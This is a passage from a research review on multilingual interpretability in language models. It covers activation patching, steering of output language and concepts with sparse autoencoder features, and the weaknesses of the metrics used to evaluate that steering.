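Fierro and colleagues and Dumas and colleagues both describe their results as differing on whether language or content comes first, but much of the apparent conflict comes from the different tasks they use and what they count as content. In factual recall, the relation comes before the language and the answer comes after it. In word translation, the concept to be translated corresponds to the answer, and it also comes after the language. Translation has no separate relation that could come first, because the task, "translate into Italian", already includes the language.

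Prompt position explains less, because all three studies patched the last token, but the text just before that token may still matter. A translation prompt names the output language right before the end, while in "La capital de Alemania es" the model has to infer Spanish from the words. This could make the model settle on the language later in factual recall. Adding "Answer in Spanish:" to the end of each factual prompt would show whether the model then settles on the language before the relation.

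The difference in methods matters more for Qian and Scherrer's late stage than for the order of relation and language. Fierro and colleagues always patched from English, so their results can't show whether a model settles on Korean as early as on English. Dumas and colleagues patched from another language, and Llama 2 switched to Italian before the concept appeared, but Italian may be one of the well-resourced Latin-script languages that switch early.

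*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) also found an early switch to a language other than English. It patched between prompts that translate phrases like "the green car" into French and "the red chair" into Dutch. French puts the noun first in these phrases and Dutch the adjective, so the next word depends on word order, language and content. In Llama 3 8B, patching from layer 14 produced "verte" (green), a French word in Dutch word order. Patching from layer 17 produced the Dutch "groene" (green), and from layer 19 "rode" (red). Averaged over many language pairs, word order changed first, then language, then content in eight of nine combinations of model and construction. However, the effect of word order alone was small, at most 10 percentage points.

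The model seems to settle word order before the language of its answer, as it does with the relation in factual recall. But Dutch at layer 17 and content at layer 19 don't fit well with Qian and Scherrer's Llama results, where content arrived at layer 14 and the choice between close languages at layer 24. The difference may come from how the studies measured a change of language. *Separating Syntax from Language* and Dumas and colleagues scored only the next token, while Qian and Scherrer counted a switch only when at least half of the distinctive letters in the whole output belonged to the new language. A patch at layer 17 could therefore make the first word Swedish without counting as a switch in their results. Scoring the first token of their outputs separately would show how much of the late language stage remains under a next-token measure.

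Studies that use a lens find that the switch happens even later. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) found that words in the target language increase most sharply in the last three layers of Llama 3.1 and the last four of Aya-23. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual questions, the English answer ranked first around layer 21, and the target-language answer overtook it only in the very last layers. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) applied the tuned lens to Llama 3 8B and found that, in replies that switched to the wrong language, English words stayed ahead of target-language words in the final layers.

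These results are consistent with the patching studies, because a lens shows when words in a language appear, while patching shows when an activation can determine the language. The activation at the last token can encode "answer in Italian" for many layers before any Italian word becomes likely. The final layers may also fail to produce the correct language even when the middle layers encode it.

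A model can work out the language and the content of its answer in largely the same layers, rather than one after the other. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed coloured shapes to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, and asked in English, German, French or Chinese which shape was green. They found 32 attention heads in layers 19–34 that read the shape from the image, and another 16 in layers 19–35 that add the language. They then replaced the outputs of each group with its outputs for a different image and a question in another language. Patching the image-reading heads made the model name the other image's shape in 82.0% of cases and never changed the language. Patching the language heads changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never made the model name the other image's shape.

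The two sets of heads work in almost the same layers, so a whole-activation patch at a single layer would not easily separate their contributions. *Translation Heads* (2026) takes a similar approach to text, patching individual heads in Gemma 3 12B across 20 translation directions. Patching individual heads on Qian and Scherrer's sentences could show whether separate heads bring in English at layer 16 and content at layer 17, or the same heads bring in both.

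## Does steering a language feature change only the language?

Qian and Scherrer's sparse features failed to switch Gemma 3 4B to English, but other researchers have changed a model's output language with a single SAE feature. They often describe this as changing the language while preserving the meaning. Comparing a model's outputs on the same prompt with and without steering tests this claim. The steered output should be in the target language and have the same meaning as the unsteered output.

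A full test needs five measurements:

- the share of outputs in the target language, usually according to an automatic classifier
- the share that keep the meaning of the unsteered output
- fluency, since a string of French words can pass as French without making sense
- the effect of an unrelated direction of the same length, because any large change to the activations can damage the text
- the result of simply asking the model for the language

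A study has to measure language and meaning on the same outputs. Suppose 90 of 100 steered outputs are in French, and 66 of those keep the meaning. Steering then produces French with the meaning kept 66% of the time. A study that scores meaning only for the French outputs would report 73% (66/90), because it leaves out the ten outputs that never switched. Now suppose that asking the model for French gives 80 French outputs out of 100, and 76 of those keep the meaning. Steering produces French more often, but asking is more likely to produce French with the meaning kept (76% versus 66%).

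### One feature at one layer

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by changing one SAE feature at one layer. They ran the models on 1,000 English sentences and their translations into each of four languages, and looked for the features whose average activation differed most between English and the target language. They then added the chosen feature's direction, scaled by that difference. This keeps the intervention fairly natural, because the feature's activation differs by the same amount, on average, between ordinary text in the two languages.

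The test used 500 English prompts, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because", which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. A program called fastText identified the language of each output. To measure how close each steered output was in meaning to its English prompt, Chou and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two using LaBSE, an encoder that turns sentences from many languages into vectors. Outputs in the wrong language scored 0. At each layer, they tried three features and reported the best.

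Steering had little effect in the early layers. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the meaning score rose sharply at layers 23 and 29 and was highest for Spanish and French at layers 29–36. The smaller model showed a similar pattern.

For comparison, Chou and colleagues put "Please generate in Chinese", or the equivalent for another language, before each prompt. The last two columns of the table divide the average meaning score by the share of outputs in the right language, which removes the zeros. (This assumes that wrong-language outputs also scored 0 when the model was only prompted.)

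| Language | Right language, steered | Right language, prompted | Meaning, steered | Meaning, prompted | Meaning without zeros, steered | Meaning without zeros, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.509 | 0.277 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.435 | 0.444 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.458 | 0.595 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.395 | 0.477 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

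Steering produced the right language more often than prompting in all four cases. Among outputs in the right language, the prompted ones were much closer in meaning to the prompt. That doesn't make them better continuations, because a mere translation of the prompt would score very highly, while a good continuation adds new content and so scores lower. Chou and colleagues also used different models for the two methods, prompting the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B and steering the base version.

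The paper measures how much outputs vary without steering by generating two English outputs for each prompt. The average similarity between the two was 0.456. The paper concludes that steering can preserve meaning about as well as generating twice in English. But 0.456 is the similarity between two outputs, whereas the steering scores measure the similarity between an output and its prompt. Comparing each steered output with an unsteered one would be a fairer test.

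In one printed example, the unsteered model continues "A just society should provide" with a passage on Canadian pensions and unemployment insurance. When steered towards Spanish, it writes about education and training. Both continuations are reasonable, and the steering may not have caused the change of topic. The model samples its words at random, so two English runs might differ as much.

Other examples are clearly worse. In the Chinese continuation of "Inflation affects the society by", people move their trust from one government to another because of ventilation ducts. The Chinese continuation of "Replication in experiments ensures" is a multiple-choice exam with a question about wind-farm equipment. A Japanese passage on online education uses the English words "It" and "They" as subjects. A classifier that checks only the language of the output could count all of these as successes.

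### Features from text in one language

Chou and colleagues needed translated sentences to find their features. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique use only text in the target language and sequences of random tokens. To find Polish features, for instance, they take 100 Polish sentences and, for each one, draw about as many tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. They keep the features that are active in nearly all the Polish sentences and discard any that are also active in nearly all the random sequences:

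S_specific = S_language \ S_random

The backslash means "except those in". The random sequences have no coherent content, so a feature active in nearly all of them probably responds to something general, such as punctuation or spacing. One of the discarded features is active on 88% of all tokens.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this filter removed almost every candidate and left fewer than five features per language. Without the filter, the share of steered outputs in the right language fell by a factor of about 18, even after the researchers retuned the other settings.

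Wong and colleagues also removed the top two features for each language, one layer at a time. This made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on the others, which is evidence that the model uses these features when it processes the language. Removing the English features, however, changed almost nothing. They suggest that this is because English is entangled with general concepts. The filter could also be responsible, since a vocabulary with many English word fragments would put English into the random sequences.

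To steer the model, the researchers added up the remaining features' directions, weighted by their average activations, and rescaled the result. They added this vector at the last token each time the model generated a new token. The prompt asked for a translation into "a target language" without naming it, so the language had to come from the steering. The test covered 12 languages and three collections of sentences. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the short word sequences it shares with a human translation. They calculated BLEU only for outputs in the right language, then multiplied it by the fraction of outputs that were in the right language.

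The table compares LangFIR with a prompt that names the language and with DiffMean, which performed best on average among the seven rival steering methods. DiffMean steers without an SAE by adding the difference between the average activations in two languages.

| Model | Method | Right language | BLEU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | LangFIR | 62.2% | 23.5 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | DiffMean | 53.5% | 28.1 | 15.3 |
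| Gemma 3 1B | naming the language | 82.4% | 26.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | LangFIR | 72.2% | 34.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | DiffMean | 85.3% | 27.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | naming the language | 94.0% | 37.8 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LangFIR | 67.7% | 35.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DiffMean | 74.2% | 29.8 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | naming the language | 95.2% | 36.6 | 34.7 |

(The products are averages over languages and datasets, so they don't exactly equal the other two columns multiplied together.)

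LangFIR had a slightly higher product than DiffMean in every model. In the two larger models, it produced the right language less often, but its successful translations were better. Some of that advantage could be because the sentences that switched were easier to translate. In an extreme case, LangFIR scored a perfect 100 on one set of Portuguese translations, but only one output in a hundred was in Portuguese.

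The averages also hide large differences. With Llama, LangFIR produced Chinese for 90% of the sentences from FLORES+ but for none from Tatoeba, a collection of short sentences. The researchers had used four of the languages to tune the settings separately for each dataset, and they steered at layer 18 for FLORES+ and layer 12 for Tatoeba. Whether the Chinese features work therefore depends heavily on how they are used.

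Naming the language in the prompt worked best for translation, but not when the models had to read an English passage and answer questions about it in another language. In that task, models given the language name still almost always answered in English. Their F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 10.8, compared with 19.4 for steering with LangFIR and 13.2 with neither method. The gain from steering was modest. All three models were base models, and chat models would probably follow the instruction more often.

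The comparison doesn't include a random direction of equal length. The closest substitute is a PCA method that steers along the directions in which activations on target-language text vary most. It produced the right language only 4–10% of the time, compared with 2–6% without steering, so a large push isn't enough to switch the language. But Wong and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each method, so the PCA results don't measure how much a random push of LangFIR's size would damage the content.

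Steering strength also affects content. As in Andrylie and colleagues' experiments, steering too hard made the output incoherent, though it stayed in the target language.

### Overwriting a few hundred coordinates

In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025), Zhong, Cheng and colleagues work with single coordinates of the residual stream instead of features. They noticed that a small set of these coordinates changes sharply between the middle and final layers of Llama 2 13B, although Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument gives no reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful. The changes happen as the logit lens goes from showing English words to showing words in the target language.

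With as few as 50 sentences in a language, they average the activations at a middle layer and at the final layer, and select the 400 coordinates with the largest difference. That is 8–10% of the total, depending on the model. While the model runs, they overwrite those coordinates at one layer and leave the others alone:

h[i] ← α μ[i]

Here μ[i] is the average final-layer value of coordinate i for the target language, and α sets the strength. Unlike adding a direction, overwriting deletes the coordinates' previous values.

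They tested five languages with a translation prompt like LangFIR's. In Llama 2 13B, 96.9% of outputs were in the right language, compared with 63.7% when they steered with Tang and colleagues' language-specific neurons, but the successful outputs had a lower BLEU score (16.7 compared with 22.4). Overwriting more coordinates in Llama 2 7B also produced the right language more often but lowered BLEU, which suggests that some of the coordinates encode more than the language.

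The sets of coordinates for different languages overlap. In Llama 2 7B, the sets of 400 for Chinese and Japanese share 193 coordinates, and those for Japanese and French share 88. Two random selections of 400 from the model's 4,096 coordinates would share about 39. Some of the shared coordinates may just distinguish other languages from English.

The results are hard to reproduce under other settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, Zhong and colleagues report 93.9% of outputs in the right language. When Wong and colleagues ran the method for *LangFIR*, they got 24.4%. The choice of languages can't explain this, since the figure for Spanish also fell, from 99.0% to 32.0%. The difference may be because Zhong and colleagues used a steering strength of 0.4, while the rerun tried 0.2 and 0.6 but nothing in between.

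Question answering again suffered more than translation. With English prompts and answers, Llama 2 13B had an F1 score of 68.2. When Zhong and colleagues steered it to answer in German, Spanish or Chinese, the best average was 27.4. Part of this drop comes from the task itself, because the model could copy English answers from the passage but had to translate answers into the other languages.

### Does the dictionary or the layer matter more?

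Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, suspected that language steering is unreliable because researchers train most SAEs on English text and choose layers by trial and error. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained one set of SAEs on 21 languages and another on English alone, with the same settings and amount of text.

Their prompts made the task harder by giving the instruction in one language, such as German, while the steering pushed the translation towards another, such as Arabic. The table shows results for their own SAEs at the best layer they tested, alongside results for public SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. SpBLEU is a version of BLEU for text in many scripts. The last column is spBLEU multiplied by the share of outputs in the right language, a rough equivalent of LangFIR's product.

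| Model and layer | SAE | Right language | SpBLEU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 14 | 21 languages | 54.4% | 24.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 14 | English only | 52.2% | 24.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 14 | Gemma Scope | 45.0% | 15.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 21 languages | 57.0% | 22.5 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | English only | 60.9% | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | Llama Scope | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

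Al Ghussin and colleagues conclude that multilingual SAEs consistently outperform English-only ones. These numbers don't strongly support that conclusion, since the difference is small in Gemma and the products are equal in Llama. Results for summaries were also mixed.

One reason may be how they build the steering vector. They average all the feature activations for the target language, subtract the average for the other languages, and decode the result. Because the decoder is linear, this equals the difference between the SAE's average reconstructions:

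W_dec z̄⁺ − W_dec z̄⁻ = mean(x̂⁺) − mean(x̂⁻)

Here z̄⁺ and z̄⁻ are the average feature activations for the target language and the others, and x̂⁺ and x̂⁻ are the reconstructions. The vector is therefore the DiffMean vector minus anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. Any two SAEs that reconstruct the activations well will give similar vectors, whatever their individual features respond to, so successful steering with such a vector doesn't show that any single feature controls the language.

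This may also help explain Llama Scope's failure. Al Ghussin and colleagues attribute it to weak separation between languages, which they link to Llama Scope's mostly English training and its design. But *LangFIR* used SAEs from the same collection and produced the right language 67.7% of the time. When Wong and colleagues built a vector from all the features instead, the rate was 11.2%. Llama Scope evidently contains useful language features, but averaging over the whole dictionary can obscure them.

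To choose a layer without trying them all, Al Ghussin and colleagues compute a vector for each language, its average activation minus the average for the others, and correlate these vectors with each other. They then take the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix:

f = λ_max / Σ λ

The quantity f is the share of the variation that lies along a single axis. The method uses f to measure what languages share and 1 − f to measure how separate they are, and steers at layers where both are about 0.5. This rule picked layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layers 13–15 in Llama. Of the five layers reported for each model, the best products were at layers 14 and 15. Layer 23 was much weaker, with only 24.3% of outputs in the right language.

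However, the rule may work for a different reason. Subtracting the average for the other languages cancels out anything that all the languages share. If half the languages had the vector a and half had −a, f would be 1, even though the two groups' vectors point in opposite directions. A high f could mean that one contrast, such as Latin script versus other scripts, dominates the differences between languages.

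Choosing a layer only by how often the output is in the right language can also favor one that does more damage to the translations. With Gemma Scope at layer 6, 74.4% of translations were in the right language, far more than at layer 14, but the translations were worse, with an SpBLEU of only 8.0.

### What a meaning score can miss

LaBSE was trained for retrieval, so that a sentence's vector is closer to its translation's vector than to those of other sentences. If most of the other sentences are about something else, the topic and a few distinctive words are enough to identify the translation. Training then does little to make the encoder distinguish "The court approved the merger" from "The court did not approve the merger". It could also give a high score to a translation that changes "15 flights" to "50 flights" or one surname to another. A high LaBSE score is therefore good evidence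 that two sentences share a topic, but weaker evidence that they state the same facts.

Steered models do make such mistakes. One sentence in the study by Al Ghussin and colleagues describes sales rising after a man's 2013 appearance on the show "Shark Tank". The steered Russian translation leaves out the year and calls the show "Tank". In another example, a human summary says that Theresa May called an election for 8 June, while the steered Arabic summary puts it in May. Both outputs are otherwise sensible and on topic. But ordinary translations contain errors too, so only a comparison with unsteered output could show how many of the steered model's errors come from steering.

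*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In Llama 2 13B, neuron steering had a BLEU score of 22.4 and overwriting coordinates had 16.7, but their BERTScores were 0.936 and 0.921, respectively. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods preserve meaning about equally well. They may be right, since BLEU penalises good paraphrases, but the scores alone don't show whether a difference of 0.015 comes from style or a missing clause. In one of their examples from Llama 2 7B, weak steering at layer 27 made the model leave out "even if the prices are higher".

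A long translation can mean the opposite of the original and still get a high BLEU score, because a missing "not" affects only a few of the word sequences that BLEU compares.

Before relying on a measure, researchers could test it by changing one name, number or negation in each of a set of good human translations and seeing how far the score falls. If the score barely changes, the measure can't show that steering preserves these details. They could instead list the facts in each unsteered output and have bilingual readers check whether the steered version keeps them.

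### When the claim is justified

The claim that a feature changes the language but not the content is justified if clean success is high on new prompts, the text is fluent, and steering with an unrelated direction of equal length doesn't have the same effect. Steering should also change the content no more than asking the model to respond in that language does. For open-ended prompts, the difference between two unsteered outputs should serve as a baseline, because their content will also vary. The claim then holds for the model, layer, steering strength, languages and task tested.

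None of the four studies meets this standard. They don't score fluency separately or test a random direction of equal length, and their measures of meaning would miss some factual errors. The evidence supports narrower claims. For example, adding one feature at a suitable layer usually makes Gemma-2-9B continue an English prompt in Chinese, often on the same topic.

Even if adding a feature changes the output language and nothing else, the model may normally choose its language in another way. A feature in a late layer, for example, might only make French words more likely. Once the model has written one or two of them, the French already in its output could keep it writing in French. Steering only the first few tokens would show how much of the effect comes from that earlier French text.

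The model may also have more than one mechanism for choosing its output language. When Gandikota and colleagues switched off the 16 language heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, the model could still answer in Chinese. An early trace of Chinese in the residual stream also reaches the output through other heads and late MLP layers. A researcher could therefore control the output language through the 16 heads without finding everything that normally determines it.

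LangFIR's ablations go further than steering because they show that removing a language's feature harms the model's predictions in that language. But a model that predicts Polish less well may still write in Polish. To test whether a feature controls which language the model uses, a researcher would have to start with prompts that the model answers in Polish without steering. The feature should become active before the first Polish word, and removing it should make the model give the same answer in another language. If the model still answers in Polish, only worse, the feature helps it write Polish but doesn't control which language it uses.

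## Does steering a concept feature work in other languages?

Steering a content or style feature should change what the model writes without changing the output language, the reverse of steering a language feature. Brinkmann and colleagues' grammatical features did roughly this in translations, but the team adjusted the steering strength for each language. A harder test is to find a feature using some languages and then steer with it in others.

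### Slang in nine languages

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, ran this test for informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. To find features that respond to informality and not just to particular words, they used words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "sick", which can mean ill or impressive. Native speakers chose 130 of these words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian, and the team collected 8,621 labelled uses of them.

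For each SAE feature i, they measured how much more often it was active on the slang uses:

Δᵢ = P(fᵢ > 0 | slang) − P(fᵢ > 0 | literal)

At layer 20, only 10 features were in the top 100 for all three languages, while 210 were in the top 100 for just one. Ten is still far more than chance would produce. Across 10,000 random shuffles of the slang and literal labels, the three top-100 lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven.

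That shows that the features activate across languages. To test whether they also steer the model across languages, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the 10 features, rescaled the result to length 1, and added it at layer 20 with strengths from −150 (formal) to 100 (informal). The model completed 20 phrases, such as "In my opinion, the movie was", in nine languages. The search for the features had not used six of these languages (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic).

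GPT-4o-mini rated each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). In the held-out languages, the average fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. The correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, compared with −0.40 to −0.51 in the three source languages.

The size of the push alone doesn't explain this effect. Vectors made from 10 random features left formality between 0.42 and 0.49 in English and German, even at strengths of ±150. Over the same range, the shared features moved German formality from 0.660 to 0.205.

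The ratings themselves are less certain. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated well with human ratings in German (0.80) and English (0.77), but less well in Hebrew (0.47) and Russian (0.37). German was the only held-out language with human ratings.

### Why did some completions switch to English?

About 90% of the completions stayed in their language, and most of the others switched to English. The 90% is an average over all six strengths, including zero, and all nine languages, including English. Switches were more common at positive strengths, so the switch rate for informal steering must be higher than the average of about 10%. If half of the roughly 108 switches happened at strength 100, for example, 30% of the 180 completions at that strength would have switched.

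Switching also affects the formality score, because English slang in a Thai completion would count as informal. But switching probably can't explain the whole shift. If 30% of the held-out completions at strength 100 were English slang with a score of 0.1, the rest would average about 0.31, well below 0.548.

Kialy and colleagues attribute the switches to an English bias in the model's output vectors. When they multiplied the shared features' directions by the unembedding matrix, about half of the features promoted informal words, mostly English ones such as "dudes", "vibes" and "swag". Another feature distinguished slang from literal uses in Hebrew and Russian but not at all in English, yet it promoted "stuff", "crazy" and "gonna". On this view, the feature is neutral and the English comes from uneven output vectors, as in the neutral model of the earlier FLOWER example.

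The rival explanation is that the feature's direction contains some English:

v = v_informal + v_English

The Hebrew and Russian feature doesn't rule this out, because an SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights. A feature could respond only to Hebrew and Russian slang and still push the model towards English. Like the logit lens in the FLOWER example, the word lists can't settle the question. Kialy and colleagues accept that their shared features may work partly as an "English-anchored hub".

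General disruption is a less likely cause, because completions stayed in their language most often at negative strengths, even though −150 is a bigger push than 100. A model may still fall back on English when nothing else indicates a language, as BLOOM did when Riemenschneider and Frank steered it with neurons found in Spanish text.

To compare the two explanations, one could estimate an English direction from ordinary text and remove it from the steering vector. If the switches stopped and formality still fell, the vector probably contained a separable English part. If the switches continued, biased output vectors would be more likely, although the estimated direction might have missed some of the English.

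A developer could also suppress an English feature while steering, to keep the model from switching to English. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a similar fix for a Qwen3 model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. Suppressing one highly active Chinese feature removed the Chinese. This is only one example, and preventing a switch this way would not show whether the concept feature caused it.

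### Borrowing features for maths

A model may solve a maths problem in English but fail on it in Thai. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the Thai prompt activates the necessary features too weakly. They tested this in Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using English or Spanish as the reference language.

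To select features, they took problems that the model solved in English but not in Thai, and recorded the most active SAE feature at each token of both solutions. They kept the features that were the most active at some token in the correct English solutions but never in the incorrect Thai ones. Of these, they discarded the half that appeared in the most English solutions, which they expected to reflect general writing patterns, and the tenth that appeared in the fewest.

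The steering vector weights each remaining feature by how much more active it is in correct English solutions than in correct Thai ones:

Δh = α Σ (z̄_f,English − z̄_f,Thai) d_f

Here z̄ is a feature's average activation and d_f is its direction. Song and colleagues added this vector at layer 20 for every token the model generated. The table shows accuracy with English as the reference language. MATH500 has harder problems than MGSM, a set of school maths questions.

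| Benchmark and language | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, steered | Qwen, unsteered | Qwen, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Thai | 48.2% | 49.2% | 60.8% | 63.7% |
| MATH500, Korean | 49.2% | 52.4% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
| MATH500, Vietnamese | 48.2% | 51.8% | 63.7% | 66.6% |
| MGSM, Thai | 78.4% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| MGSM, Korean | 76.4% | 78.4% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| MGSM, Swahili | 75.6% | 79.2% | 15.2% | 19.6% |

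Accuracy rose in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark, reference language and target language, including those with psychology questions. Many gains were small. For example, Gemma solved three more of the 311 Thai problems in MATH500, and Qwen one more of the 250 Korean problems in MGSM. The team chose the features using the model's right and wrong answers on the same benchmarks, so new problems would be a stricter test.

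On MATH500, steering Gemma with random features as a control lowered its accuracy in Thai and Korean but raised it to 52.3% in Vietnamese, slightly above the 51.8% for the chosen features. The chosen features' gain in Vietnamese is therefore poor evidence that they matter. Suppressing the chosen features in English was more informative. It lowered accuracy from 56.9% to between 50.2% and 54.0%, depending on which target language the team had used to select them, while suppressing random features lowered it only to about 55%.

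Steering mostly did not change the output language. Song and colleagues split the answers into sentences and identified the language of each. The share of sentences in the target language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in 37 of the 40 settings. In the other three, it rose by 1.7 points for Swahili in Qwen, and fell by 4.5 points for Thai and 9.3 points for Vietnamese in Gemma. Both drops were on MATH500 with Spanish as the reference language.

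These two drops are large enough that answers in another language could account for some or all of the accuracy gains. With steering, Gemma solved seven more problems in Vietnamese, but nine more of its answers were counted as being in another language. In Thai, it solved two more problems, and 11 more answers were counted as being in another language. Scoring accuracy only on answers in the target language would show whether the gains came from those answers.

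Even when steering doesn't change the share of answers in the question's language, that share can be low to begin with. Qwen answered only 64% of the Thai MGSM questions in Thai, with or without steering.

Even when every answer stays in Thai, the steering could make the model's internal processing more like English in general, as well as activating reasoning features, because the vector is a difference between English and Thai activations. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that adding ordinary differences between English and target-language activations improved accuracy on tasks that models learn from examples in the prompt. In Song and colleagues' comparison, a vector made from activation differences without an SAE raised accuracy in 8 of 12 settings, though the SAE features did better in 11.

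The features seem to contain more than English wording. Of the 28 that the team selected for Korean, 25 were active in both languages, and some responded to ideas such as quantity or equality. The other three responded only to "of", "the" and "to", so these features are unlikely to help with Korean arithmetic and could introduce unwanted English.

Features selected for Korean or Thai also raised Bengali accuracy on MGSM from 75.6% to 78.8%. Features selected for Bengali itself raised it to 81.2%. In Telugu, features selected for other languages added only one or two correct answers.

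### Three ways a transfer can mislead

Steering a concept feature may also change the language of the output. In the data, stronger steering makes the intended property more common, but fewer outputs stay in the target language. Scoring only the property would count this as a success. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, avoid this by requiring each output to have both the right sentiment and the right language. A random vector of the same length is a useful control here too, if the study also records the language of its outputs. If the random vector causes as many switches to English, the concept feature isn't specifically responsible.

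Steering may also have little effect where the target language is poorly aligned with the source. The output stays in the same language, but its content doesn't change, or the text becomes incoherent as the steering strength increases. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) cites evidence that models separate language from meaning best in the languages they have trained on most. But a weak effect doesn't prove poor alignment, because the model may be bad at producing the steered property in that language.

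Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, ran the controls that help tell these causes apart. They computed directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in six languages by subtracting the average activation on plain image captions from the average on figurative text. Across 408 combinations of model, language pair and figure of speech, a direction from another language raised the share of outputs with the intended figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. Bengali was the most difficult target:

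| Bengali output | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| Direction from another language | 0.6% | 13.3% |
| Direction from Bengali | 2.9% | 20.6% |
| Asking for the figure of speech | 20.8% | 61.1% |

In Ministral, the Bengali direction worked much better in Bengali than directions from other languages, as one would expect if the languages are only partly aligned. In Qwen3-8B, even the Bengali direction had little effect on Bengali, so poor alignment can't be the whole explanation. Yet directions from Bengali worked well in Qwen's other languages, raising the rate by 18.9 points on average. Qwen therefore represents figurative Bengali in a way that transfers to other languages, but steering rarely makes it write figurative Bengali.

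Liu and colleagues also split each language's direction into a part along the average of the other languages' directions and a remainder. Steering with the average alone worked at least as well as steering with the language's own direction in 15 of 24 comparisons, while the remainder did worse than the full direction in all 24. This supports a shared component, though it may not be specific to one figure of speech, because averages for the wrong figures also had some effect. Perhaps this is because all the directions contrast figurative text with image captions and so include differences in genre.

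Steering too strongly can also look like poor alignment between languages. Laurent and colleagues steered sentiment in Gemma 3 4B with vectors made from lists of positive and negative words. A vector based on 11 languages was about two and a half times the typical length they measured for Javanese, and at full strength it could make the output incoherent. Testing several strengths in each language would show whether weaker steering works. With the best settings, a vector made from English words alone succeeded for 95.0% of English outputs, but only 54.7% of Basque and 25.6% of Sundanese outputs. Using all 11 languages raised the success rate to 60.7% for Basque but only to 27.2% for Sundanese.

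The hardest failure to detect occurs when a concept differs between cultures. Steering changes the property score and the text stays fluent and in the same language, but native speakers don't recognise the intended property in it. A reply that counts as friendly in English might seem too familiar in Javanese, for example. Laurent and colleagues warn of this because their word lists were translated from English and kept the English sentiment scores. A judge with the same English assumptions would approve of the output, so better automatic scores can't reveal the problem.

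The right control is to have native speakers rate the outputs without knowing which were steered, and to compare the direction imported from another language with one built from examples that native speakers chose. If the raters accept text produced with the local direction but not with the imported one, at any of several steering strengths, the two directions probably represent different concepts. This is mostly not a problem for maths, because the correct answer is the same in every language, but what counts as informal, polite or funny can differ.

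### Using a feature found in English

Testing a feature only in English can't show whether steering with it also pushes the output towards English, or whether a strength that suits English is too strong for Javanese. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) show how much the strength matters. They extracted directions for 14 behaviours, such as formality and refusal, from English text and combined each with a direction for one of nine output languages.

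With constant strengths, the average score over nine models was 49.6 out of 100, on a measure that is low if the answer does poorly on language, behaviour or relevance. The score was 70.6 for English and 26.5 for Arabic. The team then trained small functions, called gates, that use the current activation to set the strength of both directions at each layer. This raised the average to 82.5, above the 72.4 for asking in the prompt. The directions didn't change, so English directions can be useful in other languages even when a fixed strength makes them look ineffective. But the gates learned from examples of the desired language and behaviour together, so this doesn't show that an English feature will work without further adjustment.

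A feature that steers well may still be a poor detector. The strongest of Kialy and colleagues' 10 shared features was active on 60% of English slang tokens, but only 29% of Russian ones and 24% of Hebrew ones. A developer who used it to flag slang would miss about three-quarters of the Hebrew cases, even though steering with all 10 features makes Hebrew output less formal. Karne similarly found that feature labels often fail in Serbian.

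A feature that works in English is therefore a reasonable starting point for other languages, but it may not work in all of them. Anyone who relies on it for moderation or safety needs to test detection and steering separately in each language. Low-resource languages need the most testing, because steering often works worst in them and automatic judges are less reliable.
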